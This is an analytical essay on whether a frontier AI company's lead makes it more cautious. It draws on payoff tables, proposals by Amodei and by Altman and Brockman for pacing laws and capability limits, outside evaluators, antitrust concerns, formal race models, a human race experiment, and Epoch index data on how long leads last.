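A company that delays a training run while it is ahead makes only its own model safer, and only until a rival catches up. Some people therefore care less about who is ahead. They accept that a lead lets a company be careful, but doubt that the company will be careful unless a law, or an agreement that outsiders can check, binds both it and its rivals.

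### Caution as a collective action problem

Askell and colleagues put this view in economic terms in 2019. They describe responsible development as a collective action problem: every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each expects to do better by hurrying, given what it thinks the others will do. They set out the choice as a table of payoffs for two companies. With invented numbers, one company's side of the table might look like this:

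| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 0 |
| Company hurries | 8 | 4 |

Let *p* be the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful. Being careful is then worth 10*p* on average, and hurrying is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Being careful is the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds. Both companies would prefer that everyone be careful, but a company that puts *p* at 60% will still hurry.

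Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each changes one of these numbers. The conditions are more trust between the companies (raising *p*), a larger gain when both are careful (raising the 10), a smaller loss from being careful alone (raising the 0), a smaller gain from hurrying while the rival is careful (lowering the 8), and greater harm when both hurry (lowering the 4).

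Suppose an outcome is worth 8 to a company if it and its rival are both careful, 3 if both hurry, and 0 if only the company is careful. A lead mainly raises the 0, because a company that is far enough ahead can be careful alone and still finish first. If the 0 became a 5, and hurrying alone were worth less than 8, caution would be the better choice whatever the rival did. But if the company valued extra sales more than a safer industry, hurrying alone might be worth 12 to it. It would then hurry despite its lead if it thought the rival had more than a one-in-three chance of being careful, and trusting the rival more would only give it more reason to hurry. A penalty of more than 4 for hurrying would make caution the better choice in every case.

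Similarly, the three researchers expect that a company certain to be first would invest in safety as far as regulators, liability law and the market give it reason to. But they also think close competition makes cooperation harder, and they cite research on technology races in which a front-runner with a bigger lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. They call the purely profit-driven company a worst case, since people who run companies care about other things too.

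Examples from other industries support the case for rules. Drug companies, like AI developers, gain from being first, but regulation, liability and market pressure stop them from cutting safety below a certain level. In the American nuclear industry, a body set up by the industry inspects power plants, and a government regulator can impose penalties. The chemical industry's voluntary programme has no such backing, which may be why experts generally consider it less successful.

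If this view is right, companies should take more care when their rivals are under the same obligations, and a bigger lead should make little difference without such obligations. There have been few chances to test the first prediction since 2022. As late as July 2026, employees of the leading companies wrote that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development deliberately.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's proposals

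"Pacing the Frontier", a statement that Clark mentions in his newsletter, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the missing tools that would give society the option to slow down later, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. The statement had 1,224 signatures when it came out, and Mowshowitz reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

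Mowshowitz quotes one count that found nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff signed the letter, against about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, which was easy for them because it committed them to nothing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that the letter played down the danger. Mowshowitz partly agreed, but he thought stronger wording would have put off many of the signers.

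Amodei proposed three steps of his own in September. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

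In November he outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists them, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) gives more of the detail:

1. Companies would assess a model's risks when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as for its release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
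2. Government agencies or approved outsiders would test models and audit companies. The authorities could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every company would admit independent evaluators with access close to an employee's.
4. A company would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
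5. Models above certain levels of ability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities could stop their training or deployment.

Most of these rules also apply inside the company, so they would cover internal leads, which rules about releases alone would not. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care.

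A developer that observes the waiting period keeps more of its lead if the law makes its rivals wait too. In the earlier invented example, Developer A finishes a model four months before Developer B. If A alone waited 90 days before using its model to build a successor, it could lose up to three months of its lead. If the law made B wait as well, B would lose about as much time after finishing its own model, and A would still be about four months ahead. Both companies would have three months to study each new model before using it to build another.

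Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* points out how far this falls short of Amodei's recommendation. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. One would expect this gap if companies accept longer delays when their rivals must accept them too. Anthropic may also just want to try out the idea before giving up more time.

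A law would have to define "much more capable", which could be difficult. A company might avoid the wait by building a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, though the testing and safety standards would still apply to them.

### Altman and Brockman's limit

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his five principles, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limit would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at a series of capability thresholds before going further. At the first threshold, the main question would be how well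 people can monitor the model.

OpenAI had already suggested something similar in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which proposed a cap on how much frontier capabilities could grow each year and an international authority with powers of inspection. The new proposal uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. Altman and Brockman call it their closest approximation to a model's IQ and want to use it alongside other tests. OpenAI has begun publishing its own scores, although they are commercially sensitive.

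Perplexity is easier to calculate than most measures of ability, but companies can compare scores only if they test on the same text and none of their models has seen it in training. Perplexity also gives little direct evidence of what a model would do with access to a computer network. The proposal sets no figure for the limit, and Altman called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

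Thresholds would put a leader at a greater disadvantage than a waiting period would. The leader reaches each threshold first and has to stop until it can show that its safeguards work, while its rivals keep advancing towards it. A leader that prepared its safeguards early could move on sooner, which would give it a commercial reason to spend money on safety.

Altman and Brockman write that they increasingly make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards. Even an excellent standard wouldn't solve that problem unless companies could tell whether their rivals were following it.

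### How evaluators would make promises believable

Suppose A promises not to use its new model to work on the successor for 60 days. B cannot tell whether A has kept the promise. An evaluator with an employee's access can read internal records, check which models are doing which jobs, and question staff, then report whether A kept its word without revealing A's methods. If the evaluator's organisation also had people inside B, each company would have reason to believe the other. In the payoff example, their reports might raise *p* from 60% to 90%, which would make caution the better choice.

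Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pacing. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he wants them to examine training as well as finished models. Six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic similar to an employee's since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. OpenAI has also promised to admit evaluators.

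METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outside evaluators can find things competitors would miss, since METR learned of three unreleased models. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so a rival would have to trust METR's judgement. Six people also can't watch everything in a company with thousands of employees and tens of thousands of AI agents, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can send them away.

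Evaluators can report a broken promise, but they can't punish anyone for it. They would help most where companies want to be careful and fear only that their rivals won't be. A company that would rather hurry even if its rivals were careful also needs the threat of a penalty, which is why Amodei's proposed law pairs evaluators with an authority that can stop a training run. The paper *Coordinated Pausing* describes several schemes of this kind. In one, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers agree to pause if any model fails. In another, the law requires developers to test their models and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

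### Antitrust law and the charge of self-interest

Companies that agree to slow down together may break the law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that opponents could describe such a deal as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation, which raises problems under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Existing exceptions, including one for joint research, give only partial protection. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for a waiver that would let companies discuss joint limits.

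Antitrust officials were sceptical of an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

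Kanter's answer works for some kinds of cooperation. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are developing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). This resembles sharing technical information about cyberattacks, which US antitrust agencies said in 2014 was generally acceptable. But Mondaq notes that the 2014 policy doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate how fast they develop models or when they release them. A law like the one Amodei proposed in November would avoid much of this difficulty, because each company would be obeying the government and wouldn't need a deal with its competitors.

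Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had earlier called for a slowdown days after it reportedly filed to sell shares.

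OpenAI replies that it wants many companies to succeed, under standards that allow for different technical approaches. Amodei's support for stricter state laws and continued liability is also hard to explain if he mainly wants to protect Anthropic. Still, the critics have a point about the waiting period, which would leave A four months ahead of B. Preserving the lead makes the rule acceptable to a leader, but it also protects the leader's position. The criticism applies less to capability thresholds, since they give rivals a chance to catch up.

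### Washington and Beijing

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Punto Informatico thinks the incoming Democratic Congress may improve the chances of a law, though Trump can still veto it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes the US government could already, with very little preparation, require American companies to pace their work. If so, the main obstacle within the United States is a lack of political will, and the employees' missing tools matter mostly for an agreement with other countries.

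Some politicians want to go much further than Amodei. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

Amodei's worry that a complete halt would let authoritarian states get ahead also applies to his own waiting period if Chinese developers don't observe it. If each wait delayed American companies by its full length, two to six waits would use up a lead of six to twelve months, though the actual delay would probably be shorter. Amodei replies, and Mowshowitz agrees, that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of holding China back, such as controls on chips.

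Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the chip controls stay in place, but the controls make an agreement harder to reach. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI and signed the employees' letter, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with and other countries could join later.

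Such an agreement would also need verification, and neither government seems likely to let the other's evaluators work inside its companies. In 2023 OpenAI proposed tracking computing power and energy use, which inspectors could do partly from outside. That might reveal a large training run, but not whether a company was using a finished model to help design the next one, which the 60 to 90 day wait is meant to prevent.

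## Whether race models predict that a leader slows down

The three views differ on whether a developer takes more care as its lead grows. Researchers have built race models, in which developers trade safety against the chance of finishing first, to work out what a self-interested leader would do. One of the earliest models supports the view that a lead makes a developer more cautious, and more strongly than people who hold that view usually do. Later models that change one or two assumptions give different results.

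### A leader that spends its whole lead on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

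A team values its own success at 1, any disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it minds the rival winning. A team doesn't care who wins if its enmity is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by a gap of *d*. Once the leader has chosen its safety *s*, the follower has two options:

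- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
- It can overtake the leader by setting its own safety just below *s* − *d*. Its AI then works with a probability of almost *s* − *d*, and this is what overtaking is worth.

Overtaking is the better option when *s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. So a leader that takes more care than *d*/*e* loses the race. Up to that point, extra safety costs the leader nothing, because it still wins and its AI is more likely to work. It therefore chooses

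*s* = the smaller of 1 and *d*/*e*

This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give, though they leave out the algebra.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower can't gain by overtaking, because letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to it, and winning with a safety of just under 0.2 is worth no more. If enmity rises to 1, the leader must lower its safety to 0.2 to keep the follower from gaining by overtaking, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

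| Gap between the teams | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

The follower is less careful than the leader by the size of the lead, so the leader barely wins. The leader uses its whole lead for caution and would use any further lead the same way until its AI was completely safe. The frontrunner that Bostrom later described, with "enough slack" to accept a slower, safer system, behaves similarly.

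The leader in the model is so careful because it has no other use for its lead. It gets the same prize whether it wins narrowly or easily, whereas a company that stays ahead for longer usually sells more. It also loses everything in a disaster, while a real company would bear only part of the harm. Capabilities are fixed too, so the leader can't use its time to pull further ahead, as sceptics expect. If any of these assumptions is dropped, the leader may have a reason to keep some of its lead.

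### When teams cannot see each other

A leader that knows only its own capability can't match its precautions to the gap between it and its rival. It is therefore more careful in a close race, and less careful when far ahead, than it would be if it knew the gap. With two such teams, Armstrong and colleagues find that each chooses a safety of *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, where *c* is its capability and *e* is the enmity. With a capability of 0.8 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of about 0.53 whatever its rival's capability. If it knew the gap, it would choose 0.4 against a rival with a capability of 0.6, and complete safety against a rival with a capability of 0.1.

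Teams may also be unsure of their own capability. They then all choose the same safety, because they have nothing to tell them apart. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the formulas for two teams give these average chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability only | 56% | 67% |
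| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

The danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, which Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard. Whether teams are safer knowing only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's parameters. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams are safer if they know both capabilities. But if capabilities range up to 2, which makes skill matter more and cutting corners matter less, two teams with an enmity of 1 are safer if each knows only its own. The chance of disaster is then 33%, compared with 42% when they know both.

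In 2013 the three researchers thought real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build. Today's companies know much more, though not about their rivals' unreleased models, so they fall somewhere between the last two rows of the table.

### The rush to release first

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer-reviewed, drops the assumption that only the final winner matters. It describes two companies that each decide when to release a model. The longer a company waits, the better and safer its model becomes, though the improvement gradually slows. The first to release gets more than half the market.

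In the main example, the first company to release gets 70% of the market, and the value of future income shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. A company with no rival would release at time 2.40, when its model reaches 91% of the best possible quality. The best date for society, counting the harm from poor models, is slightly later, at 2.64. But two equal competitors release at 0.38, when quality is only 32%. They would earn more if both waited, but each fears that the other will go first.

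In this example, companies release early mainly because of competition, which brings release forward by about two units of time. Ignoring harm to the public brings it forward by only 0.24 units. One would therefore expect a company with a slow rival to wait much longer.

Qi concludes the opposite, that a company developing faster than its rival releases even earlier, and cites OpenAI's position in 2023 as an example. This conclusion is doubtful, because a slower company gains little by releasing a poor model first and for a while would rather follow. The faster company can therefore safely wait until just before its rival would want to release first. With the paper's numbers, a company facing an equal must release at 0.38, but one facing a rival half as fast could wait until about 0.62. Qi later predicts that companies with a large jump in capability will delay more, which fits this reasoning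 better than it fits the earlier conclusion.

So a lead does lead to some delay in a race to release, but the company still releases far earlier than the 2.40 it would choose alone. The delay isn't clearly caution either. The race model uses one number for both quality and safety, so a company that waits to finish its product also makes it safer without meaning to. With frontier models, however, the extra ability that makes a model sell can also make it more dangerous.

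On these assumptions, a compulsory wait before release can make things worse. If a company has to announce a finished model, stop developing it and then wait, it will announce earlier to keep its place in the queue. A wait of 0.19 would leave the release date at 0.38 but cut the model's quality from 32% to about 17%. The problem disappears if the company can keep improving the model while it waits, as Amodei's proposed waiting period would allow.

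### Slowing down to be caught

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast their capabilities grow at any time, from 0 to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, representing what safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. Once the more capable company is above the threshold, a disaster could end both companies' profits, and the risk may increase the further above it that company is. Each company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*.

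The leader's decision comes down to a comparison of rates. If it slows from full speed to the speed of the threshold, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of profit growth. If its rival slows as well, the leader also stops losing business to the rival's progress, so the net cost is only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Fudenberg and Koh compare these costs with the danger of racing, which they summarise as a single rate, the effective hazard:

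- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the danger is too small to justify slowing down, even if both companies do it. They race.
- Between the two costs, the companies may race or may pace themselves along the threshold. Either pattern can last, because each company is doing its best given what it expects from the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, a permanent race can't last. Even a leader whose rival will never slow down does better by slowing for a while.

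In the worked example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between them, so either pattern is possible. The leader is exactly at the threshold, with a lead of 0.1. If it races, its future profits are worth 0.3448 for each unit of its present profit rate. If it slows until the rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, they are worth 0.3396, so racing is better. But if the rival will slow down after catching up, the same formulas give about 0.370, so slowing is better.

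The leader therefore decides based on what it expects to happen once it no longer has a lead. This supports the view that caution depends on agreements, though the agreement needn't be written down. Each company only needs to expect that the other will race if it races itself. Fudenberg and Koh assume the companies care only about profit, and they note that concern for wider losses would make pacing easier.

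A bigger lead can make this leader *less* willing to slow down. It gets the full benefit of joint pacing only after its rival has caught up, and in the example its profits stay flat until then. With a lead of 0.5 instead of 0.1, slowing down at once is worth about 0.337, less than racing. Racing becomes the better choice once the lead exceeds roughly 0.29, though the inputs are illustrative, so this threshold doesn't translate into a number of months. A bigger lead has the opposite effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, because the leader there stays in first place while it takes precautions, whereas this leader lets its rival catch up. If the hazard is above 1, the danger alone is enough to make the leader slow down, whatever the size of its lead.

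In a second version of the game, a company sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys its model, after a fixed delay. A company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before the other responds. When the danger is in the middle range, pacing is sustainable only if the delay is short enough. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, the longest delay that allows pacing is about 0.6.

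Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance often makes a race safer. The two papers seem to contradict each other because they make different assumptions about what a company can do with information. In a single race, a follower that learns how close it is can use that information only to cut its precautions and try to overtake. When companies can keep adjusting, each can also speed up in response to a rival, and expecting that response discourages both from speeding up.

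### More rivals and a bigger prize

A developer's lead over its nearest rival may matter less than how many companies are in the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more companies, more goes to speed and a disaster becomes more likely once AGI arrives. They also find that above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off.

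A company, even one in the lead, can recognise the danger of AGI and still rationally keep racing to build it. If it expects others to build AGI anyway, it expects to suffer much of the harm whether or not it takes part, and racing at least gives it a chance of winning.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the pressure to hurry. In the model, three identical companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race starts with AI that automates programming for AI research and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any company destroys all three.

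Slower research usually makes the race safer, because safety researchers have longer to learn. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. The answer for a company acting alone is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how strongly an earlier finish improves the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because a company counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The rest of the formula is the pull of the prize.

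With three companies, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, a company accepts another month only if that month cuts the total hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. A rule binding all three to maximise their joint profits would require a cut of only 0.25 points. The racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while under the common rule they finish in 69 months with a 6% chance.

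A company that adopts the common rule's slow pace alone achieves much less. Its rivals cut the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring. If all three companies had to raise the share of computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25%, they would feel safe enough to race harder. That would offset some of the benefit, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%.

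These percentages describe a scenario rather than a forecast. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project and sets *κ* so that racing companies spend half their computing power on research. The prize looks powerful partly because of that assumption about spending. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a racing company accepts a month's delay only if it cuts that chance by at least 1.7 percentage points, which is still nearly seven times the cut the common rule requires.

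No company in Gan's model has a lead, but a lead can be added to the formula for the prize. A company a year ahead of two level rivals then has a 55% chance of winning, up from one third when all three are level. Leaving aside the danger it adds, one more month of head start raises a company's expected payoff by about 2.5% when all three are level and by about 2.1% when the company is already a year ahead. A year's lead therefore reduces the prize's incentive to hurry by only about a sixth. With a lead of only a few months, a company would be almost as keen to hurry as its rivals.

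This depends on the leader never being certain to win. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader is certain to win if it keeps its safety at or below the limit, so it can add safety up to that point without risking the win. In Gan's contest, each extra month always improves the odds a little. Gan also considers a case where every company publishes its findings on capabilities immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, so companies would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, publication involves delays and omissions, which would bring back part of the race.

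### How people behaved in an experimental race

Since 2020, Han and several colleagues have modelled AI development as a repeated choice between safe and unsafe work. Because the choice repeats, a company can reward or punish its rival's previous choice. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a race of this kind with human participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

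The experiment had 471 participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific. The analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

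Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The players could see each other's choices, progress and risk throughout.

A player who was sure to win had good reason to play Safe in the riskier versions. When the maximum risk of a setback was 90% over nine rounds, each Unsafe choice added 10 percentage points to that risk. For a player sure to win, this meant an average loss of about 11 units, against a gain of 1.4. When the maximum was 10%, the average loss was only about 1.2 units, so Unsafe was slightly better even for that player.

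Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe in about 56% of rounds at both risk levels. In a version the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference (about a third of a standard deviation).

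The findings about leaders and followers come from an additional, unplanned analysis. The strongest pattern was that players copied their opponents. When the two were about level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han also conclude that players chose Unsafe more often when they fell behind and less often when they were ahead.

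The evidence on leaders is weaker than that summary suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. A player who chooses Unsafe half the time when level would choose it about 43% of the time when one step ahead and 57% when one step behind. The effect is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is no longer significant (*p* = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice.

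After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern seems to reverse. The published coefficients together imply that each step ahead raised the odds of another Unsafe choice by about a fifth, though the researchers don't say whether that increase is statistically significant. In a simpler analysis that ignores these differences, leaders played Unsafe slightly more often. Winners also played Unsafe more than losers overall, as expected, since Unsafe moves are faster.

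The experiment offers some evidence that a leader slows down if it got ahead without taking risks and its rival is also being careful, but no evidence that a leader slows down after getting ahead by cutting corners. People who like risk may both get ahead and keep taking risks, and controlling for one early choice can't fully separate this tendency from the effect of being ahead. Giving one player a head start at random would test the effect of a lead much better.

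Fernández Domingos and Han fitted a model to their results with four simple strategies: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, start with Safe and then copy the opponent's last move, or start with Unsafe and then copy. In their simulations, when players strongly tend to imitate whichever strategy earns most, always playing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%. Starting with Unsafe and then copying does best at 60%, and starting with Safe and then copying does best at 90%. None of the four strategies depends on who is ahead, so the model can explain why caution spreads between players, but not whether a lead encourages it.

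This game differs greatly from a company's situation. The participants played for a few pounds over about 20 minutes, with no employees or investors to answer to. They could see exactly how far ahead they were, which companies mostly can't. The harm from an Unsafe choice fell only on the winner, while an AI disaster would also hurt rivals and the public, so a company has less reason to avoid a disaster than these players had to avoid a setback. On the other hand, the players couldn't talk to each other, sign an agreement or let an inspector in, as companies could.

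The copying probably carries over better than the effect of position, since it was much stronger and many experiments with repeated games have found something similar. But companies can only copy what they can see. A competitor notices an early release within hours but may never learn that a leader has delayed a training run, so hurried choices could spread through the industry more easily than careful ones.

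## How long leads last and how to tell what they were spent on

Anyone measuring an AI company's lead has to start with the models that companies sell, whereas players in an experimental race can see exactly how far ahead they are.

### The record since 2023

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming) into a single score. Epoch AI scores only models with results from at least four benchmarks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

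By this measure, GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest run, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. That count runs to about June 2026.

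The seven weeks are for a model, though, and a company often replaces its own best model before a rival has matched it. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 and the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks later. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the first rival to equal GPT-5.4 Pro, came out 12 weeks after it. The scores and release dates that Epoch AI publishes give these recent public leads:

| Model | Released | First rival with an equal or higher score | Public lead |
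|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 15 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 12 weeks |

The scores are not precise enough to measure the length of these leads to the week. Epoch gives GPT-5.4 Pro a score of 157.9, with a margin of error from 155.4 to 165.5. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released a month earlier, scores 155.6, just inside that margin. Some of the error probably affects all models alike, so OpenAI may well have been ahead, but it's hard to be sure for how long.

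Amodei's remark that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart fits these figures. CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* (2026) quotes him as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race that close. Six weeks is 40% of the longest lead in the table and twice the shortest.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Leads over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are longer. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, according to Epoch AI. The lag depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of about three months in October 2025, but a lag of six to seven months in cyberattack and defence a year later. Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Epoch AI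 puts the range at four to 14 months.

These lags are generally measured backwards, by taking a new open model and finding how long ago a closed model first scored as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains the method using a different index. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4, which was then 3.4 months old, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already well ahead of both.

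Here, a lead means the time a rival will need to match the leader's model. This can differ a lot from the time since the leader first had a model as good as the rival's, because the frontier moves in jumps. By Epoch's scores, GLM-5.1 was the first Chinese model to match GPT-5, and it arrived eight months after GPT-5. But GLM-5.1 scored slightly higher than GPT-5, and the first American model to do at least as well as GLM-5.1 was Gemini 3 Pro, which came out less than five months before GLM-5.1.

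For a company deciding whether it can wait without losing its lead, the figure that matters is how long its rival will take to catch up. It has to guess, because nobody knows the answer until the rival has caught up.

### Why an index misses internal leads

An index can usually score only the models that outsiders can test. Epoch's list includes an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind, marked as unreleased and without a score. When a model does come out, the index counts its lead only from the release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. GPT-4's year at the top doesn't include those months.

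The rival's private months are missing as well, so one can't simply add six months to GPT-4's year. Measuring both companies from the day their models were ready gives

public lead = internal lead + rival's wait before release − leader's wait before release

If Anthropic had held Claude 3 Opus for two months (an invented figure) before releasing it, GPT-4's public lead of 12 months would correspond to an internal lead of 16 months, because OpenAI would have held its model four months longer than Anthropic did.

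Waiting to release a model shrinks a company's public lead. A company that kept its best model back until a rival had released an equal one would have no public lead, and an index would not show that it had ever been ahead. Anyone who judged caution by comparing delays with public leads would therefore misjudge the most cautious companies.

A developer can publish its own scores for an unreleased model, but they're hard to compare with anyone else's. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* reports that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index includes benchmarks that outsiders don't have. The technology writer Ramez Naam tried to convert the results to Epoch's scale and concluded that Mythos Preview had taken Claude from well below OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Ryan Greenblatt disputed that the analysis meant much.

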